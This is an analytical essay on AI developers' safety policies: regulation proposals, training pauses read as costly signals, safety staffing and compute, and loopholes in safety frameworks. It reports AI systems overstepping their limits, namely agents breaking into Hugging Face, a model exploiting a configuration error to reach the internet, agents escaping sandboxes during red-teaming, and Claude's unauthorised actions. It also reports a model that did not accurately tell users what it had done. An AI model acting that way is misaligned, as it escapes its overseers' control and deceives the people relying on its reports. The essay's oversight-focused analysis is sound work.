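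The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and mostly answered questions, whereas many of today's risks come from agents. Later tests have separated safety from capability more carefully. In 2025 Ren and other researchers published MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. OpenAI's recent tests also measure behaviour, such as whether an agent stays within its assigned task. A newer model can do badly on these tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. But the company's published comparisons usually cover only two or three of its own models, too few to calculate a useful correlation. The complaint about misleading benchmarks was well founded in 2024, but it doesn't automatically apply to the tests developers rely on now.

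### Rules that protect the companies proposing them

Some regulation costs a large company about as much as it costs a small one. If audits and risk reports cost each developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. A large company might happily pay that to keep smaller competitors out, and critics accuse Anthropic of wanting this.

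Amodei's November proposals would require risk assessments before a developer trains a frontier model or uses it internally. They would also require embedded evaluators and tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Developers would have to wait before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, for 60 to 90 days according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

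Most start-ups would probably avoid these costs because they build products on other companies' models, and the rules concern frontier models. Anthropic's similar framework from June applied only above a threshold of computing power, according to a blog summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). The rules would hurt most the companies trying to catch up with the leaders. They would need to build safety teams that Anthropic already has, and could be blocked from training models until they did.

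But the waiting period would set the leaders back most, because their models are the most useful for AI research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Anthropic plans to try its own waiting period, but for only 14 days. Perhaps it fears losing ground if it waits longer alone. That would give even a company with no interest in shutting out competitors a reason to want a law.

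Amodei's proposals on China fit the self-interest theory better. He wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block remote access to data centres from China, and take stronger action against distillation. These measures would hamper Anthropic's cheaper rivals, and Nvidia and other suppliers would lose the sales. They might still be good policy, since stolen or copied models may lack safeguards, but Anthropic would give up very little.

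Amodei's position on the law is harder to explain as protection for incumbents. He asks for a federal minimum that most state laws could exceed, and says that compliance shouldn't shield a company from liability. A company seeking comfortable rules would normally want one weak federal standard that overrides state laws, and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic had been less demanding in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would accept a federal law that overrode state rules on the same safety matters, provided the law was at least as strong as the company's own framework.

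What a company gives to legislators is better evidence of what it wants than an essay. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with several congressional offices leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some of what the company would eventually like. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a draft to show what it is asking for, and that this one suggested Anthropic would accept far too little. The requests in the November essay go further, and Anthropic's lobbying over the next bill will show how many of them the company will fight for.

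*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks had attacked an earlier plan for federal oversight as a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their long queues. He predicted that models would wait so long for approval that China would win. But delaying every American developer would hurt Anthropic too, and it would benefit only if it lost less than its competitors.

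The field of AI safety is small, and *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative site Hot Air, argues that many of the organisations likely to supply auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. That is a good reason to exclude evaluators with recent funding from a developer and to let a public agency choose the evaluators, but not much of a reason to have none.

Critics on the other side think the rules would demand too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta couldn't game. If he is right, the requirement wouldn't keep competitors out, because the reports would be easy to produce, but it wouldn't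 protect the public either.

The industry's political spending also complicates the theory. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage AI regulation. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) also reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

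OpenAI is one of the largest incumbents, and would have as much reason as Anthropic to want rules that keep competitors out. Instead, its president helped pay for a campaign against regulation, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the group behind it. This counts against the idea that the leading developers as a group are using safety to protect themselves, but it supports the accusation that OpenAI speaks in favour of caution while its executives work against laws that would require it. However, an executive's donation isn't company policy, and some OpenAI staff objected to it.

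Public First, a political group backed by Anthropic, by contrast gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator known for AI safety bills. The donation is consistent both with sincere support for regulation and with hope of profiting from it. The content of the rules is therefore a better guide than the motive, especially where a law sets its threshold and who appoints the evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the company currently winning that competition should be trusted to police it.

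### Costly signals

Any company can promise to be careful, so a promise alone is weak evidence that it will be. An action is more convincing if it would be too expensive for an insincere company. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain how education might reveal a worker's ability to employers.

Suppose a pause costs a developer an amount C in lost sales and lost ground. The developer gains R from a better reputation, fewer lawsuits or friendlier regulators. A sincere developer also values the reduction in risk for its own sake, at S. An insincere developer will pause only if R is greater than C, while a sincere one will pause if R + S is greater than C. Pausing therefore reveals sincerity only when

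R < C < R + S

Suppose a pause would cost a developer $500 million and bring it $200 million in business benefits. Only a developer that also values the added safety itself, say at $400 million, would pause. But if an accident has brought the threat of lawsuits and the business benefit of pausing rises to $600 million, a developer that cares only about profit would pause too. An expensive pause can therefore reveal very little about a company's motives when it has just had a scandal.

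OpenAI's first slowdowns of 2026 came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it delayed work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed one of its own models for that reason. Astra had not been involved in the break-in, and OpenAI began releasing it less than a month after the delay was imposed.

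On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said it needed time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, but smaller training runs, product work, and most research and deployment continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much ground it lost. Commenters on the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* noticed that the company was vague about when the pause had taken place. One suspected, without offering evidence, that the pause was an excuse for disappointing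 finances.

The lasting measures are a better sign than the two weeks. OpenAI will keep paying for its new monitoring after the news coverage ends, and TechSpot reports that this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models need to run.

Anthropic first used OpenAI's pause to make itself look good, saying its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unauthorised actions and that it had paused some training too. The pause covered its riskier training environments and lasted several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that product teams stopped developing new features and that Anthropic moved staff to security until set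 conditions were met. Customers could still use Claude, and other development continued. Stopping work on new features was a real sacrifice, and fixed conditions are harder to fake than a fixed date. But Anthropic, too, was responding to embarrassing incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

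OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause was more than a show because it closed real escape routes, though an insincere company might well have paused in the same circumstances.

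At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model never reached the public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, and the next day it still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

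Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant OpenAI couldn't sell a model it had already trained, which makes the decision more convincing than another promise. But its customers got a successor between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned release, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI also released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October, even though that model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that Terra stays within scope better than its predecessor and matches GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work at a tenth of the price per token. Releasing Terra is consistent with the stated reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which concerned that model's behaviour, but it also reduced what OpenAI lost by waiting.

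Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and security. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay, and the company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It continues to sell its existing models. Amodei reasonably argues that six weeks is a long time in such a close race, but Anthropic loses less if the computers it had reserved can serve more customers or run other experiments in the meantime. Outsiders also can't check whether the model would really have been ready to train in November. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's plans could confirm that, which would make the delay much stronger evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously.

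Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. A sceptic could argue that if investors bought the shares because of the delay, it benefited the company more than it cost, and a company with no interest in safety would have done the same thing.

The rise shows that the announcement didn't make the share price collapse, but not that the delay caused the increase, and the Associated Press gives no cause. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and the share prices of newly listed companies often swing widely. The essay also contained proposals that might hurt Anthropic's competitors, so even investors who reacted to it may not have been reacting to the delay. To isolate the effect, an analyst would at least have to subtract the day's movement in similar companies' share prices and compare the remainder with the normal swings in Anthropic's.

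The delay may even have been expensive. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at its stock market debut at about $1.5 trillion, so each percentage point is worth about $15 billion. If the shares would otherwise have risen by 17%, the delay cost investors more than $15 billion, although they still made money that day.

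## The case that safety work is underfunded

Many people who think AI is dangerous believe developers assign far too few people and computers to safety. Some of them have worked at the companies, including Anthropic, which has the best reputation for caution. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, complained of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

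It is hard to check whether safety work is underfunded because developers rarely publish what they spend on it. Outsiders have counted employees and publications instead, and the companies have released a few figures on computing power. These numbers are much less precise than they look, and two counts of safety staff at the same company can differ by a factor of ten.

### Staff

The best-known count of safety staff comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. Olson compares investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4%. Mentat also points out that the count leaves "safety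 role" undefined, so the 373 could include alignment researchers, policy staff or the people who remove fraudsters from ChatGPT, who do very different jobs.

Safety staffing at individual companies varies widely around the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. Other xAI engineers may do some safety work, but three people seem too few for a frontier developer, however safety work is defined.

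A count of the whole field, posted online in September 2025, has far lower figures for safety staff at the same companies. It lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, plus ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 25 safety staff to 200 in six months, so the two counts almost certainly define safety differently. The field count's figures are also educated guesses, made by finding organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visiting their websites and estimating the size of each team.

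The same count includes about 620 people worldwide in technical AI safety and 490 in policy, advocacy and related work, compared with the author's estimate of about 400 in total for 2022. The list has errors, such as counting the organisation Apart Research twice, but its omissions are probably more important. It leaves out people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, including many university researchers. Even if the true number were five times as high, the field would be about half the size of the four developers' combined workforce.

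Olson's percentage also depends on whom she compares the safety staff with. The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and accountants, who don't make models more capable. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open positions and 7% of OpenAI's. Open positions may not match the current mix of staff, but researchers are probably a minority at both companies. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, describes OpenAI as a "500-person lab", which presumably refers to its research staff. Dividing 200 safety staff by 500 researchers gives 40%, more than ten times Olson's average. That figure is too high, because some of the 200 probably work outside research.

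Critics can also point to job advertisements. In one year, sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, which suggests that both companies were expanding fastest in the work that brings in revenue.

Anthropic has since transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. At the end of November it announced that more than 100 others would follow, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That is more than twice the 40 Anthropic researchers in the 2025 field count. The transfers also take people away from making models more capable, which hiring new safety staff wouldn't do. But some of them will work on security that protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, and the company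 can move people back as easily as it moved them.

### Three definitions for one company

Suppose the developer of Heron has 1,000 employees. Fifteen do alignment research and ten run dangerous-capability evaluations. Another 25 build filters and monitors, 30 protect the weights and other systems from thieves, and 40 deal with fraud and abuse by customers. Sixty train Heron to follow instructions, admit uncertainty and refuse dangerous requests. The remaining 820 do other work.

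| What counts as safety work | Who counts | Staff | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on catastrophic risks | Alignment researchers and evaluators | 25 | 2.5% |
| Any job whose main purpose is preventing harm | The above, plus filters, monitoring, security and abuse | 120 | 12% |
| Any work that makes Heron behave better | The above, plus the 60 who train its behaviour | 180 | 18% |

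A critic could truthfully report 2.5% and the company's press office 18%. The range widens if they also disagree about the comparison group. Suppose 200 of the employees are researchers, including the 25 in the top row and the 60 who train Heron's behaviour. The narrowest definition then gives 12.5% of research staff, and adding the 60 gives 42.5%.

Which of these shares is best depends on the question. The narrow definition is the most useful for finding out whether anyone is preparing for models that might deceive their developers, but it leaves out the 30 people in security, whom someone worried about stolen weights needs to know about. A single percentage is useful mainly for following one company over time, as long as the company doesn't change the definition.

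### Publications

Anyone can count published research. An analysis from January 2026 covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 entries in Google DeepMind's list of publications. A language model used each title to estimate how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time.

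The share had risen at OpenAI and, more slightly, at Google DeepMind, but had clearly fallen at Anthropic. The companies' reputations would suggest the opposite, but the 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't support a reliable ranking of the three.

Anthropic's decline may not be real either, because the analysis apparently missed a separate website where the company publishes many of its alignment posts. Google DeepMind's safety share looks small because the company also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its chatbots.

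Developers also often publish safety research but keep secret most of the research that makes their best models more capable. A developer could raise the safety share of its publications from 20% to 33% just by publishing half as much of everything else. According to the analysis itself, the link between the share of publications and the share of effort is doubtful. It is probably too weak to support either side.

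### Computing power

Much safety research now consists of training and testing models, so adding researchers doesn't help if they don't have enough computing power. OpenAI acknowledged this in July 2023, when it promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years. The team was meant to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people.

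Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both left OpenAI, and the company had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that the team never received anything close to 20%. Fortune did not name these sources, but Leike's public complaint fits their account.

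The promise also covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could keep it while spending a shrinking share on the problem. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that fixed amount would be less than 1% of the total by July 2026.

OpenAI gave another figure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Chen told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This share is on top of whatever OpenAI was already using for safety. But it includes monitoring, which might account for all of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a model needs. If the models that OpenAI monitors used half its computing power,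 monitoring them would take another 10%, leaving none of the added resources for alignment research.

In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. For research driven by AI, the share was 12%. These are probably the most useful figures any developer has released, because Anthropic specified both the period and what the percentages are shares of. However, they are self-reported, cover only one week, and predate the autumn staff transfers.

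Judging by the 12% figure, counts of employees will probably become less informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project that Anthropic gave in April to nine AI agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. In 800 combined hours, and with about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The project suited AI agents because it had a score to improve, which much safety research lacks. The agents' work, however useful, would not show up in a count of safety staff.

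### Money

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, computing for customers, staff and other costs. The breakdown has no category for safety, even though the two Chinese companies had published detailed financial documents before they sold shares in January 2026.

For Anthropic, Epoch had to rely on press reports, from which it estimated that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research. The total was too low. Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document a company prepares for investors before selling shares, showed revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which together imply costs of nearly $12.7 billion.

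Anthropic regards safety as central to its purpose, but according to The Indian Express, the draft didn't disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers.

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion and its revenue at $16.3 billion. If all of that computing had been for research, and if the July week was typical, 6% would be about $540 million, or 3.3% of revenue. This is a rough upper limit on the computing part of safety spending. The real amount must have been lower, since much of the computing served customers. Safety researchers' salaries would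 be an additional expense.

Whether other items count as safety spending also depends on the definition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying AI's effects on the economy and society. Someone who mainly fears mass unemployment might call that safety spending, but someone who mainly fears a model escaping from its developer would not.

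thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the public version of the prospectus as an attempt to sound like a normal company, in which Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. That may be partly because lawyers write prospectuses to avoid promises. About a month later, the company delayed its next model without waiting for its competitors to do the same, so the prospectus was a poor guide to that decision.

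### A third of the research budget

The most prominent proposal for a spending standard appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper was published in *Science*, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most cited researchers in AI. A group of Western and Chinese scientists that included Bengio had asked developers for the same minimum in October 2023. Hinton told CBS News in 2025 that companies should spend about a third of their computing power on safety. Many of the same people made these appeals, so they count as little more than one independent opinion.

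Anthropic is far below this standard if its July figure of 6% of research computing is representative. To reach a third without increasing the total, it would need to devote more than five times as much computing to safety. Chen's shift would bring OpenAI to a third only if the company was already devoting at least 23% to safety.

"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" calls on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and it lists problems that researchers haven't solved, such as how to make sure that a capable model is honest, how to understand what happens inside it, and how to test it for dangerous abilities they haven't thought of. This is a good argument for spending more than 3%, but it would support a fifth or a half just as well as a third.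 The paper describes its figure as comparable to spending on capabilities, though a company that spent a third on safety could still spend twice as much on capabilities.

Calculating the right share would require estimating how much risk another million dollars of safety work removes, and the paper doesn't include such an estimate. The number is better understood as a bargaining position, because it is easy to remember and so far above current practice that nobody could meet it with a small increase. A government that turned it into law would have to define safety work carefully, because Heron's developer could go from 12.5% of research staff to 42.5% by relabelling 60 people as safety staff.

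### Work that nobody had done

When a company doesn't do work that its own staff identified as necessary, and something goes wrong, that is more convincing evidence of underfunding than percentages are. According to Newsroom America, the New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its models during training. About two and a half months after the break-in, Chen said that OpenAI monitors all training runs, so the company evidently had the money and skill to do it but hadn't made it a high enough priority.

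Anthropic also found a backlog of security flaws in its own systems, and its staff have repaired over 18,000, Mathur reports. Amodei says this is typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry, and many of the flaws may have been trivial. But all of them existed while Anthropic was training and storing some of the most capable models in the world.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, thinks such gaps result from how the company works. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI mostly fixes problems after they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that AI developers have "far less redundancy and rigor" than industries such as nuclear power. Redundancy means a second protection in case the first fails, and it is expensive because it appears to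 do nothing most of the time. However, AI developers couldn't simply copy nuclear engineers' methods, because nuclear engineers know much more about how a reactor can fail than AI researchers know about how their models can.

OpenAI's chief scientist has come close to agreeing that the industry's safety work is insufficient. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Scaling means training models with more and more computing power. The statement carries some weight because Pachocki didn't exempt OpenAI, which was scaling as fast as almost anyone.

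People who quote Pachocki sometimes leave out "for much longer". He wrote that developers couldn't responsibly continue at full speed for long, not that they had already gone too far. He was also describing unsolved problems rather than small budgets. One of his examples is that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's chain of thought, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. More money might help, but the problem might be too difficult to solve quickly at any price.

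Pachocki proposes slowing down when necessary until the industry has shared safety standards, which he wants to become mandatory. If safety research lags behind capabilities, slowing capabilities narrows the gap even without more spending on safety.

### Safety work that also sells

Some people reply that developers do much more safety work than the counts suggest, because a lot of it is part of building a good product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, which turned models that only continued a text into assistants that people would pay for. Pachocki uses it as an example of how closely progress in safety has been tied to general progress in AI. Developers have spent enormous amounts on safety if this work counts, and a definition that leaves it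 out excludes one of the field's most successful ideas.

Amodei has made a commercial version of this argument. He told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, developers have a selfish reason to fund much alignment research, and critics can worry less about funding for that work.

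Concern about underfunding should focus on safety work that customers don't reward. Heron's developer would teach the model to follow instructions even if it cared only about sales. It would have much less reason to check whether Heron might sabotage the training of its successor, or to protect the weights against a foreign intelligence service, because outsiders would suffer much of the harm if these efforts failed. Anthropic's warning to investors that safety competes with model development for resources would make little sense if all safety work paid for itself. The boundary between safety and commercial work is blurred, but a spending standard could concentrate on the work that customers don't reward.

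### A smaller share of a larger company

Another reply is that spending on safety can grow rapidly even as its share of a developer's costs falls. For example, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. If the share that went to safety had fallen from 6% to 4%, the amount would still have risen from $140 million to about $360 million. OpenAI's *the full stack behind abundant intelligence* claims generally that growth pays for continued investment in safety, but doesn't give an amount.

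Whether the amount spent on safety or its share of total spending matters depends on the work. Researchers only have to discover a reliable way to detect lying in language models once, and a budget of $360 million gives them a better chance than $140 million, whatever the company spends on other things. Monitoring, by contrast, has to keep up with use. If Heron does ten times as many tasks this year, somebody has to check ten times as many, and a monitoring budget that only triples leaves more of them unchecked.

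Safety research may also be growing too slowly to keep up with AI development. The 2025 field count found that the number of technical safety researchers had been growing by about 21% a year, while METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled in a year. These figures measure different things, and safety researchers can also use AI to work faster. But if these rates continue and each new model needs new tests and safeguards, researchers will have less time for each model.

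### Money without results

Finally, spending more on safety doesn't necessarily make AI safer. A developer could hire 500 safety researchers and have them work on benchmarks that mostly measure capability. Some people who want the companies shut down go further and think the world would be slightly safer if the companies had no safety teams at all. Few people in the field would accept that, and it is hard to reconcile with cases such as OpenAI searching for ways out of its own sandboxes and fixing the real flaws it found.

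Money helps most where people already know what to do. For example, a company can pay for the computing power and engineers needed to monitor every training run. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. A larger budget would pay for more attempts at a theory, but nobody knows how many it will take. A developer that meets a spending target for this kind of research may therefore be no closer to knowing whether its next model is safe to train.

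## The case that safety commitments are weakly enforced

If a developer discovers that its next model is unsafe to train, someone at the company has to stop the training run, and outsiders have little power to force them to. Developers wrote safety frameworks to settle such decisions early, before a nearly finished model and impatient customers made stopping harder. Critics think the frameworks contain too many loopholes and that the leading companies have recently added more.

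### How a safety framework can fail

A safety framework has five parts, and a weakness in any one of them can make the company's promise worthless. The company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model becomes much more dangerous, and tests whether the model has reached it. If it has, the framework requires a particular safeguard. Someone then decides whether the safeguard is good enough to proceed, and someone else may be able to overrule that decision. For example, Heron's developer might promise not to release a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon unless a filter blocks nearly all requests for such help.

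The threshold may be too lenient or missing. xAI's framework of August 2025 accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on the MASK honesty benchmark. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), above certain thresholds, but Anthropic was still working out which abilities would require ASL-4. Until it did, a model could go far beyond the ASL-3 thresholds without triggering further protections.

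Tests can become inconclusive as models improve. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully replace a junior researcher at the company. By November 2025 the automated tests could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could do it. They may well have been right, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

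A company can also change a safeguard requirement shortly before it has to meet it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The new version narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, broadly employees with access to the systems that handle the model weights. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but a standard that a company can change about a week before it applies does little to constrain that company.

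The company that profits from a model usually decides whether to proceed with it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 called for the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities raised the possibility that it had reached that level, OpenAI delayed work on the model, but it also wrote the safeguards and judged whether they were sufficient. Ambiguous wording gives a company even more discretion. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

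The people who know most about a model's risks often can't stop its release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but under the company's framework, leadership makes the final decision and can also act without the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

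### Anthropic's pledge before and after February 2026

Anthropic's pledge was the best known because its September 2023 policy was the first of its kind from a major developer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

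| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay only with a significant lead over competitors |
| Strongest protections | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Standards tied to capability thresholds | A roadmap of public goals |
| Reporting | Assessments as models approach thresholds | Regular Risk Reports, some with outside review |

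A footnote to the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and urged the US government to regulate. But without that exception Anthropic had to stop, whereas under version 3.0 it continues unless it has a significant lead. If leads are as short as Amodei describes, Anthropic may seldom have to stop. It also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

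In exchange, the public gets more information. Even thezvi, usually a severe critic, appreciates the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies or alarm everyone else. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, powers over the external review of these reports. It did so in version 3.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one of three updates between early April and late May. Version 3.4 (2026) followed on 8 July and kept the appendix on competitors. Some of these changes were improvements, but a company that can rewrite its rules four times in under five months could weaken them just as quickly.

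### Restraint that depends on competitors

Other developers have similar escape clauses. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. The company describes many protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them.

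Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, had no separate clause for competitors, but its definition of danger had much the same effect. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already enabled that catastrophe, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, so the commitment to stop would not apply. Meta has since published a more detailed framework, which the Future of Life Institute credits with better descriptions of possible threats.

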